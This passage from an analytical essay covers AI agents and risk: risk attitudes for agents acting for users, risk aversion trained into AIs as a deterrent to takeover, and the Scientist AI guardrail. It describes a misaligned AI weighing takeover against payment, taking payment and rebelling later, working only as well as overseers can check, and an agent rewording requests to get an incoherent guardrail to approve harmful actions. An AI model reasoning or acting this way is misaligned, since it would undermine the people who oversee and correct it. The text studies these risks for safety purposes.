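Expected value also leaves out something people care about when the probabilities are ordinary. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare three bets:

- a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1;
- a coin toss that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001;
- a one-in-a-million draw that wins 5.5 million and otherwise loses 1.

All three options are worth about 4.5 on average, so an expected-value calculation ranks them equally, but hardly anyone would be indifferent between them. In experiments that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, 56% to 81% of participants were risk averse and only 6% to 15% sought risk. An agent that acts for other people needs some attitude to risk, and it isn't obvious whose attitude it should adopt.

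One option is a proxy agent, which copies its user's attitude as a personal assistant might. The other is an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude the developer sets. Users can then choose among such tools, as they do among investment funds.

The best argument for a proxy is that people may dislike risk for its own sake. A financial adviser might secretly stake a cautious client's retirement savings on a very risky bet and win. The adviser has done no harm if the client cares only about money, but has wronged the client if they also mind having their savings at risk. Anyone who judges the adviser by the winnings alone shows outcome bias.

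On the other hand, caution can reduce returns. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce figures from the broker Charles Schwab in which $10,000 invested in 1970 grows by 2014 to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. The aggressive portfolio's largest loss was 44%, against 14% for the conservative one, but a nervous investor with decades to wait might still be glad to have a tool that is less cautious than they are. Users' attitudes to risk are also hard to copy, because measurements of them vary with the method and the situation.

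An AI system has less reason to defer to its user when other people bear the risk. A self-driving car shouldn't copy an owner who likes to drive 30 miles per hour over the limit. In the backup example, the customers never agreed to risk their records. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that when we decide for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should take the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

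Clatterbuck and colleagues also describe a compromise, in which the agent follows its user within limits that the developer sets. This seems sensible for irreversible operations. A user can choose how much of their own money to risk, while a fixed rule limits what the agent may do to everyone else. The compromise requires the agent to follow the attitude to risk it has been given. Sun and colleagues cite research in which models tended to go back to their own preferences instead of adopting the user's. However, Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the strongest models can follow a stated threshold.

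### Risk aversion as a defence against takeover

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes a fixed cautious attitude for a different reason, which is that an AI with unintended goals might try to take over the world. The attitude applies to resources that the AI controls for itself. If such an AI wants as many resources as possible on average and thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation the better deal.

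An AI that cares less about each additional dollar would settle for much less. Forethought recommends training AIs to value wealth roughly according to

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how risk averse it is. Forethought uses α = 0.01 as its main example. The value u never rises above 1, so a 50% chance of controlling the universe is worth at most 0.5. A 51% chance of receiving $394 is worth

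0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)) = 0.5001

so the AI takes the payment. Spread over time, that comes to about 10 cents a day.

This function also protects the AI from a Pascal's mugger who promises rewards. For a one-in-a-billion chance of any reward, however large, the AI would pay at most a hundred-thousandth of a cent. But a mugger could get far more by threatening the AI. Suppose it has $3,000 and faces a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it all. The average of u then equals the value of having $2,072 for certain, so the AI would pay up to about $928 to remove a risk that almost anyone else would ignore.

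More risk aversion isn't always safer. Forethought notes that a sufficiently risk-averse AI would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394. Paying an AI to cooperate also works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover. An AI that expects its odds of takeover to improve could accept payment for now and rebel later. Also, an AI that works only for pay has no reason to do better work than its employer can check, which is a serious problem in safety research, where good work is hard to recognise.

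In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to train this attitude into four open models. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character, including the formula, and trained each model to behave as if it had been given the description. The two Gemma models learned to match the behaviour that the description produced. The two Qwen models changed much less on the main test, although their best versions did very well when the researchers changed the question format.

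As a side effect of the training, all four models became more inclined towards short-term rewards. The larger Gemma model also answered questions near the intended borderline without calculating, and was too cautious on every one. Training had produced something more like a general reluctance to gamble than the precise attitude to risk that was intended.

### Why Scientist AI needs coherent probabilities

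LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants a separate system to judge the risks. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the plan for this system, called Scientist AI, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its core is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its predictions, so it should have no reason to influence events. Used as a guardrail, the system would estimate how much an action raises the chance of a particular harm, and block the action if the increase is too large.

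A guardrail with incoherent probabilities could give different verdicts on the same action. Suppose it blocks any deletion that has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the customer records. Asked directly about the backups, it says 1 in 100,000 and allows the deletion. But when asked about the details, it gives a 2% chance that the main copy has failed unnoticed and a 5% chance that, if so, no other copy exists outside these backups. Together these imply

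0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000, which is well above the limit. An agent that learned to reword its requests could get almost anything approved.

Bengio and colleagues expect a neural network's quick, direct predictions to be "potentially incoherent". To address this, they propose a second component, the Explainer, which suggests unstated facts that bear on the question, such as whether the main copy has failed. The predictor estimates the probabilities involved and combines them using the law of total probability. Training penalises the predictor when these estimates conflict. The predictor gets a perfect training score only if every answer matches the one that exact Bayesian reasoning would give from the same data and starting assumptions.

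The training data would also separate facts from claims. If a manual states that the company keeps three copies of everything, the data records only that the manual's author wrote this. The predictor has to estimate whether the statement is true. When the predictor's uncertainty is large, the system can decline to answer.

Much of this exists only as a list of requirements. Current language models have no such training. Potash found that some models persistently contradict themselves, in ways that vary from question to question, so no single correction would remove the contradictions.

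The main safety result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof doesn't establish values for R or C, but Bengio and colleagues argue less formally that both should be small, because the disasters they have in mind would take many coordinated underestimates of harm, which are unlikely to arise by accident.

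The result therefore doesn't cover mistakes caused only by too little data or computing power. The backup example could easily be one of these. A predictor that had seen no sign of trouble with the main copy would give the same low estimate however it was asked, and the guardrail would let the deletion through. Coherence makes a guardrail harder to trick, but it doesn't supply missing facts. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) points out that an agent can be fully consistent and still disagree with well-informed judges.

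### Would human-like intuition be safer?

One advantage of human errors is that other people can foresee them. A manager who knows that staff grow careless after a long run of successes can require a check before every deletion. It is harder to write such a rule for an AI system whose mistakes follow no familiar pattern.

A reviewer who shares an agent's errors is a poor safeguard against them. Suppose an agent and the engineer who reviews its work each fail to recognise 10% of dangerous deletions. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of dangerous deletions get past both, but if they always miss the same ones, 10% do, as many as without a review. People can more easily catch the mistakes of an agent that errs differently from them, provided they know roughly where to look.

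A system can also have good reasons for caution without a human feel for danger. The calculator in the backup example went wrong because it trusted its estimate of 1 in 100,000 completely. Suppose it allowed a 1% chance that the estimate rested on a false assumption, in which case the risk might be 1 in 100. The overall risk would then be at least

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000, however small the original estimate was. The expected loss is now at least $200, so the calculator pays $50 for the check. The extra caution comes from allowing for its own mistakes, which people often fail to do.

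A broader argument is that important decisions should be left to beings who are themselves vulnerable to bad luck. On this view, fear and past losses teach people when to stop, and a machine that can't be hurt never learns this. However, an agent that doesn't know whether another copy of the records exists is uncertain in the way that matters for the decision, whether or not it feels anything. Being at risk also doesn't reliably make people careful. Attie-Picker's drunk driver could have died on the way home but drove anyway. Surgeons make good decisions about operations in which only the patient's life is at stake.

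Accountability is a better reason to leave some decisions to people. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that an agent is accountable for an action only if it understands what made the action right or wrong and can defend its conduct or change it. In 2024 they didn't expect AI agents to meet that standard soon. Until AI agents meet it, a person should approve irreversible operations, even if the AI is the better judge of the odds.
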